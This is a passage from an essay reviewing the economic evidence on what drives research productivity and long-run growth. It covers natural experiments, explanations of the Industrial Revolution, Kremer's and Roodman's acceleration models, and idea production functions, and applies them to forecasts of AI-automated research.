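The Soviet case applies only partly to AI. The shortage of posts that ended many young mathematicians' careers would not stop anyone from running a million copies of an AI system, which doesn't need tenure. AI systems could also read far more papers than any human expert, which would ease the shortage of attention. Laboratory space, patients for clinical trials and computing power for experiments are harder to multiply. The Soviet case is evidence that much of the potential gain from a jump in the number of able researchers can disappear when the institutions around them stay the same, but it doesn't establish that a surge of AI researchers would be wasted. Growth models represent this crowding with a single parameter, λ, which is below 1 when additional researchers partly duplicate or displace one another's work.

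### Markets, shared knowledge and wartime research

Firms fund research positions when they expect to sell the results. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) tested this with American drugs. Some drugs are used mostly by the young and others mostly by the old, so as the baby-boom generation aged, the potential market grew for some kinds of drug and shrank for others. This is a good natural experiment because drug companies did not cause these population changes. The paper found that a 1% larger potential market led to roughly 4 to 6% more new drugs of that kind.

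An effect of that size can't hold for the whole industry at once. If companies respond to an ageing population by moving chemists from one disease to another, the number of drugs rises sharply in the growing category and falls in the other. The study therefore shows clearly that demand influences which diseases companies research, but it is weaker evidence that demand increases the total amount of research. The finding still matters for AI forecasts, because the companies that own automated researchers will also choose which problems to give them.

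Researchers also need access to each other's results. When the First World War broke out, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers lost much of their contact with each other, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading work from abroad with those who had relied on leading work from home. Scientists cut off from foreign work published less in the top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations. The damage was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The main difficulty with this evidence is that a world war disrupts science in many other ways. Comparing scientists within the same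 country removes much of this disruption, but not any that was worse in the fields that relied more on foreign work.

Borjas and Doran found that publishing research doesn't by itself make it accessible. English translations of many Soviet journals had existed since 1949, and Americans had had them in their libraries for years. But after the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American citations going to Soviet papers from before the collapse was 40% higher than the earlier trend implied. Americans used this work more once they could talk to the people who understood it.

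During the Second World War, the US government changed many of these inputs together. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and firms to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) found that places with more wartime research in a technology patented more in it until at least the 1970s, long after the contracts had ended, and also gained high-technology firms and jobs. This suggests that a large enough push can start local growth that sustains itself.

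Unlike the NIH windfalls, the wartime contracts were not close to random, because officials wanted results quickly and sent the money to places that already had strong laboratories. Gross and Sampat can compare these places before and after the war, but some of them might have pulled ahead anyway, and some of their gains may have come at the expense of other towns. We also can't tell which part of the programme mattered most, because officials supplied money, recruited the best scientists, set the goals and guaranteed a buyer, all during an emergency. Other economists have used wartime production to test whether making more of a product lowers its cost, which is a separate question about experience curves.

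### Why the results do not add up to a theory

Together, these studies show that a modest change in money, the supply of able people, demand or access to knowledge changes what researchers produce. Observing two trends rise together could not establish this. But combining the studies' estimates may not be enough to predict the effect of automated research.

The changes in these experiments are far too small to tell us how AI would affect innovation. The Soviet émigrés added about 1% to the number of mathematicians in America, or 2.7% weighted by citations, while AI might multiply research effort by ten or a hundred. An estimate from a small change gives the slope of a curve at one point, and many curves can share that slope. In the NIH study, the average research area received $40.6 million and had 24.8 related patents, and the windfall estimate implies an elasticity of 0.44 at that point.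 The table shows what three curves predict for a tenfold increase in funding. All three pass through the average area with the slope that Azoulay and colleagues estimated.

| Shape of the response | Patents at ten times the funding | Multiple of today's patents |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 122 | 4.9 |
| Constant elasticity of 0.44 | 68 | 2.7 |
| Curve that levels off at 44 patents | 41 | 1.6 |

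Chance differences in funding near a cutoff cannot distinguish between these curves, because they change an area's budget by far less than a factor of ten. Better data of the same kind would make the estimate of the slope more precise but would not reveal the curve's shape.

The shape also depends on things the studies hold fixed. When one research area receives a windfall, it can hire postdocs and buy reagents without noticeably raising wages or prices. If every area received ten times the money in the same year, wages and prices would rise, and there would be too few trained people to hire. Over a longer period, research could become easier to expand as universities trained more scientists and regulators built faster procedures. The influx of 336 Soviet mathematicians shows the short-run problem on a small scale. It cannot show how American universities would have responded to 300,000,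 because they would almost certainly have had to change their hiring.

Spillovers are also hard to measure. Most of these studies compare a group that the change affected with a group that it did not, so anything that helped both groups equally drops out of the comparison. If a Soviet theorem eventually improved the work of every mathematician in America, Borjas and Doran's comparison would count that improvement as part of the general trend over time. Azoulay and colleagues caught some spillovers by tracing citations from patents back to grants. They would have missed over half of the patents if they had looked only at the intended disease. But citations do not record a student who learned a technique on a grant and used it at a company ten years later. In an earlier study of scientists who lost a star collaborator, Azoulay and two co-authors admitted that they could think of "no experiment,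 natural or otherwise" that would reveal everything a star had contributed to a field.

Even with perfect tracing, patents would be a doubtful unit of output, because they range from worthless to worth billions of dollars. To value the extra drug patents, Azoulay and colleagues had to decide how to divide a drug's sales among the eight or so patents attached to it. $10 million of NIH money leads to about $23 million of drug sales if the patents contribute equally, and $187 million if each one is essential. They preferred the lower estimate but declined to give a rate of return, because it might convey false confidence. Relating patents to the technology level A in a growth model is even harder, because nobody knows how many patents or papers make up a 1% improvement in A.

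No study varies the intelligence of researchers while holding everything else constant, and this is the gap that matters most for AI. The Soviet émigrés and the German stars were unusually able, but they also differed from their colleagues in knowledge, reputation and contacts, and their intelligence was within the human range. Trials of AI tools come closer, because they vary the help a person receives, but they mostly measure speed on tasks someone has already defined.

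Growth models usually describe how ideas come about with an equation such as dA/dt = α·R^λ·A^(1−β), which combines research (R) with the existing stock of ideas (A) through fixed exponents. Charles Jones, an economist who builds such models, wrote in 2005 that this approach is elegant but that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct" (quoted in Borjas and Doran). Each experiment tests a small piece of such an equation in one field, and none tests whether the exponents stay fixed when research grows a hundredfold.

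### What local estimates can rule out

Forecasters can still learn something from the experiments. A theory that applies to very large changes must also apply to small ones, and several simple theories fail on the small ones. British firms just inside the limit for tax relief patented more than firms just outside it, which would not have happened if progress merely arrived with time and research budgets had no effect. Nor can public research simply displace private research dollar for dollar, since Fieldhouse and Mertens find higher productivity across the whole business sector. The evidence on Soviet mathematicians is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every additional able researcher adds a full share of output, whatever happens to posts and attention.

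The studies also suggest that researchers can often partly work around shortages, at least when changes are small. In most of the studies, researchers produced more when one input improved, or less when it worsened, while the other inputs stayed roughly the same. The exception is the Soviet influx, where posts and journal space stayed nearly fixed and total output showed no clear rise. Under a strict bottleneck, where nothing helps until the scarcest input grows, the other studies would have found no effect unless each had happened to examine the scarcest input. Cash may well have been the scarcest input for small British firms, but it is awkward to assume that NIH grants, drug markets and foreign journals were also the scarcest inputs in their cases. The estimates don't show how well researchers could work around shortages after a tenfold increase in one input.

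Forecasters could make better use of these results by testing their models against them. Anyone with a model of automated research can set its inputs to match a past event, for example by adding 336 very productive people to a field with a fixed number of posts, and check whether the model reproduces what happened. If the model wrongly predicts a boom in American mathematics in the 1990s, its author should find out why before using it to predict the 2030s. A model that passes the test may still fail at a hundred times the scale.

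## What does economic history show about the causes of progress?

Economic history includes much larger changes than the small shifts in research inputs that natural experiments study. Income per person in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early 1300s and the early 1700s, although printing and other important inventions spread in those centuries. Over the past 200 years it has grown about 1.5% a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). If historians could agree on what caused this change, forecasters would have one well-understood case of a large and lasting acceleration.

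### Rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises the exchange between theoretical and practical knowledge. Craftsmen had long used methods that worked, but without knowing why they worked, they couldn't tell a promising improvement from a hopeless one, such as a perpetual motion machine. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement and controlled experiments, and their results became useful to people who made things. Discoveries about atmospheric pressure, for example, helped engineers improve the steam engine. Mokyr adds that Britain had many artisans who could turn a design into a working product, and a Parliament that gave privileged groups fewer chances to block change. If he is right, sustained growth should begin where scientists and craftsmen learn from one another and those who lose from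 new technology can't block it.

Robert Allen gives the most weight to prices. He argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which gave employers a strong reason to pay for labour-saving machines, and that England also had very cheap coal (summarised in Ben Garfinkel, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, 2020). On this account, a country with the same science but low wages would have had little reason to develop the machines.

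Economists who stress institutions, such as Douglass North, point to the political settlement after 1688, when Parliament limited the Crown's power over property and public debt. People invest in machines and ideas when they expect to keep the returns, so growth should follow secure property rights. Deirdre McCloskey doubts that laws or prices changed enough to explain the large rise in income. She credits a growing respect for merchants and inventors, whom people had once looked down on, so she would expect attitudes to change before output does.

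Kenneth Pomeranz considers England and the richest parts of China to have been about equally prosperous until late in the eighteenth century. But England had conveniently located coal, and its American colonies supplied cotton and sugar that would otherwise have needed land at home. He would expect a region with good markets and skilled workers but no such supplies to run short of land and fuel.

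These explanations have different implications for AI. If a lack of theory held back progress, a large increase in scientific thinking could matter a great deal, but more thinking would have helped much less if the shortage was of land and fuel. The Nobel Prize background paper suggests that AI could strengthen the exchange Mokyr describes.

### A test on English counties

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) tested several of these ideas together by comparing English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. In that period the prosperous south lost much of its industry while the poorer north industrialised. Gloucestershire dominated woollen manufacture in the mid-eighteenth century, but by 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had taken its place.

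An earlier version, *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), gives detailed results for the share of men who worked in textiles in 41 counties in 1831. With no census of mechanics from before the mills, the paper uses the 1851 census, which listed occupations by age. Men over 60 in 1851 had mostly begun their apprenticeships by the late 1790s. The share of these men who were mechanics or toolmakers, together with farm wages in the 1760s and access to nearby markets, accounted for about 70% of the variation in textile employment.

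The table shows what happened when the researchers added their other measures. The elasticities describe differences in textile employment between counties, and the ranges extend two standard errors either side of each estimate.

| Measure | Elasticity | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical skill, 1790s | 2.2 | 0.7 to 3.8 |
| Farm wages, 1760s | −6.7 | −12.7 to −0.7 |
| Distance to coal | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.5 |
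| Literacy, about 1800 | −1.4 | −5.4 to 2.6 |
| Banks per head, 1796 | −0.1 | −1.0 to 0.8 |
| Lawyers per head, 1730 | 0.0 | −0.9 to 1.0 |

Textile growth clearly went with mechanical skill and low wages, but the mills might have created the supply of mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that families paid to apprentice a son to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Fees were lower where many skilled masters competed for apprentices, and low fees predicted a large supply of mechanics later. When they used only the differences in skill that these fees predicted, the estimated effect of skill was at least as large, though less precise. This method assumes that the fees were connected with later textile employment only through skill. They also found that mechanical skill did not predict employment in shoemaking, woodworking, clothing and food, where methods had changed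 little.

The skill measure still has a weakness, because it is based on old men's occupations in 1851, after half a century of mill-building. A man who trained as a millwright could have become a machine builder because a factory opened nearby. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) uses an earlier measure, the number of apprentices to millwrights and similar craftsmen in each district between 1710 and 1750.

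The result for coal comes from comparing counties with the same level of skill, but Kelly and colleagues think that coal was one of the main reasons some counties had so much skill. Cheap heat allowed metalworking trades to grow, and these trades trained the artisans who later built machines. Holding skill fixed therefore leaves out the main way coal mattered. The researchers have better evidence against the idea that coal powered the early mills. In 1800 water still supplied about 70% of Britain's industrial power and coal only about 20%.

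The other near-zero results are also weaker than they look. Kelly and colleagues use lawyers as a rough measure of secure property. The range above means that places with twice as many lawyers per head could have had almost double the textile employment, or about half. Yorkshire and Gloucestershire also had the same Parliament and the same colonies, so comparing them can't show whether either helped England get ahead of France or China.

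Kelly and colleagues take the wage result as evidence against Allen. It does count against a simple version of his theory, in which each district mechanises because its own workers are expensive. But inventors could have responded to high wages in Britain as a whole, and mill owners could then have put the machines where labour was cheapest. Kelly and colleagues separately reply that English workers were more productive than others in Europe, so their labour was not really more expensive for employers.

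The histories of particular inventions support the view that practical skill mattered. James Watt built an experimental steam engine in Scotland in 1768, but its badly fitting cylinder held him back until he moved to a large metal works in Birmingham in 1774. France had the leading theorists of machines, yet French manufacturers couldn't make consistently good steel even with strong government support. According to Econlib, the spinning jenny did not rest on scientific principles at all. Practical skill seems to have been scarcer than theory in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, which weakens the case that a surge of good ideas would raise output by itself.

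The shortage of skilled workers eased, but it took decades. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton coped with the lack of good craftsmen by standardising their engine sizes and dividing the work into more specialised jobs. The growing textile industry then trained more machine builders, and in the 1820s Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool development.

### Why one first case leaves several explanations standing

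The county study has 41 observations, but Britain is the only observation for why one country industrialised first. Britain differed from other countries in its science, artisans, wages, coal, Parliament, colonies and attitudes, so proponents of each explanation can point to a real difference. Countries that industrialised later aren't independent tests, because they could buy British machines and hire British mechanics. Their experience is better evidence about how technology spreads than about what starts sustained invention.

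The causes may also have worked only in combination. Suppose industrialisation needed both skilled metalworkers and a government that let them profit from their work. Historians who credited skill and those who credited institutions would both have good evidence, but there would be no meaningful way to divide the credit between the two causes. Kelly and colleagues themselves reject the slogan that low wages and mechanical skills caused the Industrial Revolution, and describe it as a long process that depended on many historical accidents.

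Chance makes the causes of progress even harder to identify. Mokyr recalls that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued in 1977, only partly in jest, that Britain's lead could have been largely luck. Britain would most likely industrialise before France whether its chance of doing so was 60% or 95%. In either case, historians would look for large British advantages and find some.

### What the 2025 Nobel prize recognised

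Mokyr received half of the 2025 economics prize "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of how new products displace old ones.

A prerequisite is something growth can't continue without. We can't work out from Mokyr's conditions how much growth would rise if theoretical knowledge doubled while the number of skilled builders stayed the same. The prize also didn't settle the argument with Allen and Pomeranz, since a condition can be necessary without being the one that set Britain apart.

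In his Nobel lecture, published in July 2026 and excerpted at length by Conversable Economist, Mokyr considers whether progress can last. He argues that growth from investment, trade and better institutions eventually slows because each additional improvement adds less, but he thinks technology may be different. People who worry about a slowdown often say that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr replies that science provides ladders to the fruit higher up. The laser, for instance, gave researchers new ways to analyse proteins, study the atmosphere and detect gravitational waves.

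The laser is good evidence that a new instrument can make old problems easier, but not that such instruments arrive often enough to keep progress from slowing. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity kept falling through decades when scientists already had lasers and computers. Mokyr also qualifies his optimism. He calls continued growth "inevitable", but only if humanity is to cope with climate change and demographic change. He thinks science can produce the knowledge to deal with these threats, but he sees no guarantee that governments and companies will act on it in time.

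### Kremer's loop

The Industrial Revolution may have been a late stage of a much longer acceleration. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains such an acceleration with a model in which a larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas allow the population to grow further.

The first step concerns ideas. Since people can share them without using them up, a larger population should improve technology faster. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

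(dA/dt)/A = gP,

where P is population and g is a constant. In the idea production function, this amounts to treating the whole population as research effort and setting λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas do not get harder to find.

The second step concerns food. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that better technology eventually leads to more people, not richer ones. A better crop lets more children survive, until there are so many people that income per person falls back to its old level. If a 1% improvement in technology supports m percent more people, population grows m times as fast as technology. Combining the two steps gives

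(dP/dt)/P = mgP.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size. If 10 million people increase by 0.01% a year, 100 million will increase by 0.1% and a billion by 1%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a thousand years, all the later doublings together take another thousand, and the population in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date.

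Kremer's second step also suggests another reason incomes were flat before 1700. Mokyr thinks the inventions of that period had little lasting effect because people did not keep building on them. In Kremer's model, income per person stays flat even when people do build on them, because the gains support a larger population. We can't tell from income figures alone which explanation is right.

Growth accelerates in this model only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. When β is above zero, this means r must be greater than 1/m. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, so r has to exceed 0.33. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern American economy implies an r of 0.29, which is slightly too low. That figure may be a poor guide to farmers and craftsmen thousands of years ago, but nobody has measured r for them, and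 whether the model predicts acceleration depends on it. Garfinkel similarly found that the model may stop predicting this kind of acceleration if more recent data are used to estimate one of its main parameters.

Kremer also tested the model on societies that could not share ideas. Around the end of the last Ice Age, about 12,000 years ago, the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania lost contact with one another. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his description of how they differed by about 1500. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone needles.

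This is the order that Kremer's model predicts, but with only four regions, the right order would occur by chance one time in 24. A larger landmass also tends to have more plants and animals to domesticate, which could raise both population and technology. Henrich (2004) explains the Tasmanian case differently. In his model, people copy difficult skills imperfectly, and a small population has too few experts to make up for the errors, so it can lose skills it once had. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* adds evidence from islands, where smaller populations had simpler tools around the time of European contact. Two earlier tests, both on mainland populations, found no such pattern. Population probably matters for small, isolated groups, but it doesn't follow that an extra billion researchers in a connected world would add ideas in proportion to their number.

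### One acceleration or several revolutions?

David Roodman's 2020 report fitted an equation like Kremer's, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power. Roodman estimated that power at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Any power above zero leads to infinite output in finite time if the trend continues.

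Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this curve reaches infinity by 2047. In Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took over six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a sequence of growth modes, with roughly steady growth within the eras of hunting, farming and industry, and sharp increases in growth between them. Roodman says that Hanson extrapolated in 2000 to a new mode in which the economy would double within days or weeks. A press article reposted in Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* suggests slower growth, with another step of similar size doubling the economy within the year. Such forecasts can differ widely because there are only two earlier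 transitions to extrapolate from.

Garfinkel thinks the ancient figures can't support the claim of smooth acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even his critics largely accept this. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours continuous acceleration, showed in his reply that the conclusion depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is believable, so growth need not have sped up.

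Garfinkel also ran his own regression on population before 1700. He found a power between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means ordinary exponential growth. The data are therefore compatible with both no acceleration and fairly strong acceleration.

Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. Farming societies grew largely by clearing land and spreading crops, got most of their energy from plants and muscle, and did almost no organised research, so it would not be surprising if industrial societies grew by different rules. Christiano objects that a theory of separate revolutions needs more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He adds that growth since 1500, where the evidence is best, has risen more gradually than a series of sudden jumps would suggest. Garfinkel replies that a single transition could easily take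 several centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost in that period.

Roodman's results are compatible with both views. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of world output being as high as it was in 1820, which is mild evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a separate event. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over, but he points out that a history of sudden accelerations is no reason to rule out another. Garfinkel's criticism greatly weakens the case for a particular growth curve that goes to infinity, but it gives much less support to the forecast that growth will stay near its present rate.

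### Could AI restart the loop?

The standard explanation of why acceleration stopped is the demographic transition, in which families have fewer children as they become richer. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. After that, extra output raised incomes instead of supporting more people as it had before, which broke the link from output to population in Kremer's loop. Growth in the number of researchers then roughly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

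The fall in birth rates is very well documented, but its role in ending the acceleration is less certain. That explanation assumes that Kremer's loop had been driving growth until then. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single transition, growth could have settled at a new rate because the transition was over, whatever happened to birth rates. We would expect steady growth in the twentieth century in either case.

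Davidson argues that AI could take the place of the missing people. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output again. Since the old loop accelerated growth, he expects the new one to do the same if AI can substitute very effectively for human labour in both production and research. He concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation plausible, because slower population growth would eventually mean fewer new researchers.

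Most economists would probably find 30% hard to believe. In the largest recent survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. He gives this limited weight because the experts had seen growth figures for the twentieth century but nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI, and they didn't consider themselves leading specialists in such forecasts.

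A more serious difficulty is that additional people contributed physical work as well as ideas. They cleared fields, built workshops and tried out crops in new places. If Garfinkel is right that Kremer's model overstates the role of innovation in early growth, much of the old acceleration came from this physical work. An AI system that only did research would replace just part of what those people contributed. Davidson's condition covers production too, so his conclusion still holds, but it applies to a world where very capable robots or something else can automate physical work. We can't use the same history to predict what happens when AI automates research and leaves most other work to people.

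Kremer's model gives one reason to doubt that a single scarce input must stop acceleration. The amount of land is fixed in the model, yet growth still speeds up because better technology lets each field feed more people. The same could happen with chips or laboratories if researchers find ways to use them more efficiently. But farmers had thousands of years to adapt, so we can infer little from their success about how quickly researchers could get around a shortage of laboratories.

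The strength of Davidson's historical argument depends on how much one trusts the ancient data. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the same argument about AI, calls those data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. If the fit turned out to be an illusion, Davidson would lose most of the support he draws from the distant past. Even without that support, standard models of modern growth tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers well enough, so his case would then depend on how far economists can trust those models.

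## How do growth models explain progress, and how well are they tested?

Modern growth theory began with a model that left technological progress unexplained. In 1956 the economist Robert Solow showed that investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. If capital accounts for a third of output, doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by only about 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Growth eventually stops unless technology improves, and Solow assumed that it improves at a steady rate. Later economists tried to explain that rate with models that AI forecasters now use.

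### What each model treats as a cause

Most of these models contain some version of the idea production function,

dA/dt = α·R^λ·A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and α is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = α·R^λ·A^(−β).

The exponent λ describes how progress responds to more research at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. If crowding among researchers lowers λ to 0.5, doubling research raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β describes how past progress affects further progress. If β is zero, a fixed research effort produces the same percentage growth every year, but if β is positive, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

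Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treat Solow's steady progress as the special case where λ and β are both zero, so growth equals α regardless of what anyone does.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, research causes growth, and firms pay for research because patents let them charge others for using their ideas. The model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so growth is α·R, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), Romer knew that each discovery might make the next one harder, but he saw "no evidence from recent history" that this was happening.

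In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, a firm that improves on a rival's product takes over the market and earns monopoly profits until another firm displaces it. If a new version arrives every five years on average and each is 10% better than the last, technology grows by about 2% a year. More research makes new versions arrive sooner, so growth again rises with the amount of research. But firms may do too much research, because part of the winner's profit is only a transfer from the displaced rival, or too little, because later inventors build on the winner's work without paying for it.

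Both models predict that growth speeds up when a country employs more researchers. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers in the United States had risen greatly but growth had not sped up. He proposed that β is positive, so that steady growth requires research effort to keep growing. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so long-run growth depends on population growth. In this model, research subsidies can raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

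Economists can produce steady exponential growth in a model only by assuming that something grows exponentially, and each model leaves that assumption unexplained. Solow assumed that technology itself grows exponentially, and Jones assumed that population does. Romer assumed that a fixed number of researchers would keep improving technology by the same percentage. Forecasts of AI-driven acceleration start from Jones's model, with AI systems in place of people, so they depend on his two exponents.

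### What steady growth cannot reveal

In Jones's equation, growth is constant only if R^λ·A^(−β) is constant. That requires λ times the growth rate of research to equal β times the growth rate of technology, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R = r × growth of R.

We can therefore learn at most r from steady growth, because many pairs of λ and β give the same r. Suppose, as before, that research grows 4% a year. Technology then grows 1.25% a year if λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, if λ is 1 and β is 3.2, or if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.64, so no amount of data from this steady path could distinguish the three cases.

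They separate as soon as research jumps. If research rises tenfold at once and then goes on growing at 4% a year, the equation implies that after t years technology stands at

[10^λ − (10^λ − 1)·e^(−0.04λt)]^(1/β)

times the level it would otherwise have reached.

| | λ = 0.2, β = 0.64 | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | λ = 1, β = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before the jump | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Growth just after the jump | 2.0% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
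| Growth ten years later | 1.9% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Technology after ten years, relative to the old path | × 1.07 | × 1.39 | × 1.54 |
| Technology eventually, relative to the old path | × 2.05 | × 2.05 | × 2.05 |

In these models, r determines how far technology eventually rises, and λ determines how quickly. For a forecast of decades of progress within a few years, λ matters at least as much as r. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) similarly finds that automating research alone may speed up growth if many automated researchers can usefully work in parallel, but that growth could stay bounded if basic constraints on research persist.

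Economists don't agree even roughly on λ. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. The estimates of β in the same table range from −0.44 to nearly 1, and a negative β would mean that growth speeds up even with no increase in research.

Those values of β are far below the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, but much of the difference may come from that study's assumption that λ is 1. For a given r, a lower λ requires a lower β. Erdil and colleagues describe two reviews of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort and only weak diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. The first column of the table shows an economy of that kind, which has the same steady growth as the economy in the third column.

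### Measuring the fall in research productivity

Economists who wanted to keep Romer's result had a good answer to Jones. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, and its researchers spread out across them. Total research can then rise for decades while each product gets the same amount of research and improves at the same rate. To test this, Bloom and colleagues had to measure research on one product at a time.

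For computer chips, the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) uses the research spending of more than 35 companies, counting a conglomerate's spending only in proportion to its semiconductor patents. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35% a year. Research effort rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.7% a year. If λ is 1, β is 6.7/35, or about 0.2. Spreading researchers over more products can't explain this case, since all of them were working on semiconductors.

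American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For most of these crops, research effort grew so much faster than yields that research productivity fell, but the size of the fall depends on which research is counted. A narrow count includes only work on better seeds, while a broad count adds crop protection, such as research on pests. In one set of estimates in the appendix, research productivity in cotton falls 2.4% a year on the narrow count and rises 2.3% a year on the broad one.

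In drug development, research effort rose about ninefold from 1970 to the mid-2010s. New drug approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 were down by a factor of five from 1970. Bloom and colleagues warn that a count of drugs gives a minor compound the same weight as a major cure. They also mention Akcigit and Liu's suggestion that companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. If this repetition explains much of the decline, the remaining drugs may not be much harder to find, and companies could save a lot of work by publishing their failures.

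For the whole economy, the finding that research productivity fell is much more secure than the estimate of how much it fell. Bloom and colleagues found a comparable or larger fall when they also counted researchers in other rich countries, and in China and Russia, whose discoveries Americans can use. But their estimate of β depends on the wage they use to convert spending into a number of researchers. With two other wage series in the 2019 appendix, β falls from 3.4 to 2.5 or 2.6 and r rises from 0.29 to about 0.4, though other revisions to the data since 2017 may account for some of the change. In Kremer's model of population and technology, where the threshold for acceleration is about 0.33, growth speeds up with the higher value of r but not with the lower one.

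### Has growth become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the growth of ideas from the growth of productivity. If something else held productivity back, such as regulation or weaker competition, their method would wrongly attribute the effect to research. Fort and colleagues therefore studied two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They linked patents to confidential Census records on all private US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

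Their data show the same broad pattern: research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. Patenting also became more responsive to research spending, with the elasticity rising from 0.26 to 0.48. Doubling a firm's research budget was associated with 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more by the end. Heavily cited and breakthrough patents followed similar trends.

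Earlier studies found the opposite partly because they looked at manufacturers and publicly traded companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, so a sample of mainly manufacturers would miss most of the recent breakthroughs.

Fort and colleagues also found that sales per worker grew faster at firms whose patents grew faster, and that this link did not weaken over time. The decline was in the growth that remained after they accounted for patents. They conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. In their view, Jones's equation can appear to fit any slowdown, because an economist can choose a different β for each industry and period.

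This conflicts with Bloom and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups define an idea differently. Suppose ten researchers add one patent to a stock of 100, an increase of 1%. Some years later, ten researchers add two patents to a stock of 400, an increase of 0.5%. Patents per researcher have doubled, but percentage growth per researcher, which is what Bloom and colleagues measure, has halved. Fort and colleagues' own results are similar. The growth that patents predict stayed fairly steady while research spending tripled, which is a fall in research productivity by Bloom and colleagues' definition.

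The remaining decline still matters, and its cause is unclear. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from other firms' ideas. If so, the problem is at least partly about ideas, because Romer's theory depends on people building on each other's discoveries. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that many important ideas never become patents and that their estimates don't establish cause and effect.

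*The Rising Returns to R&D* instead finds evidence of growing technological rivalry. In US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, a firm's productivity became much more responsive to its own research. The paper concludes that the results of research must also have become obsolete faster. Aghion and Howitt's model can explain how high returns for firms coexist with slow growth for the economy. If each firm's new product mostly destroys the value of a competitor's recent one, the firms' gains add up to much more than the economy's.

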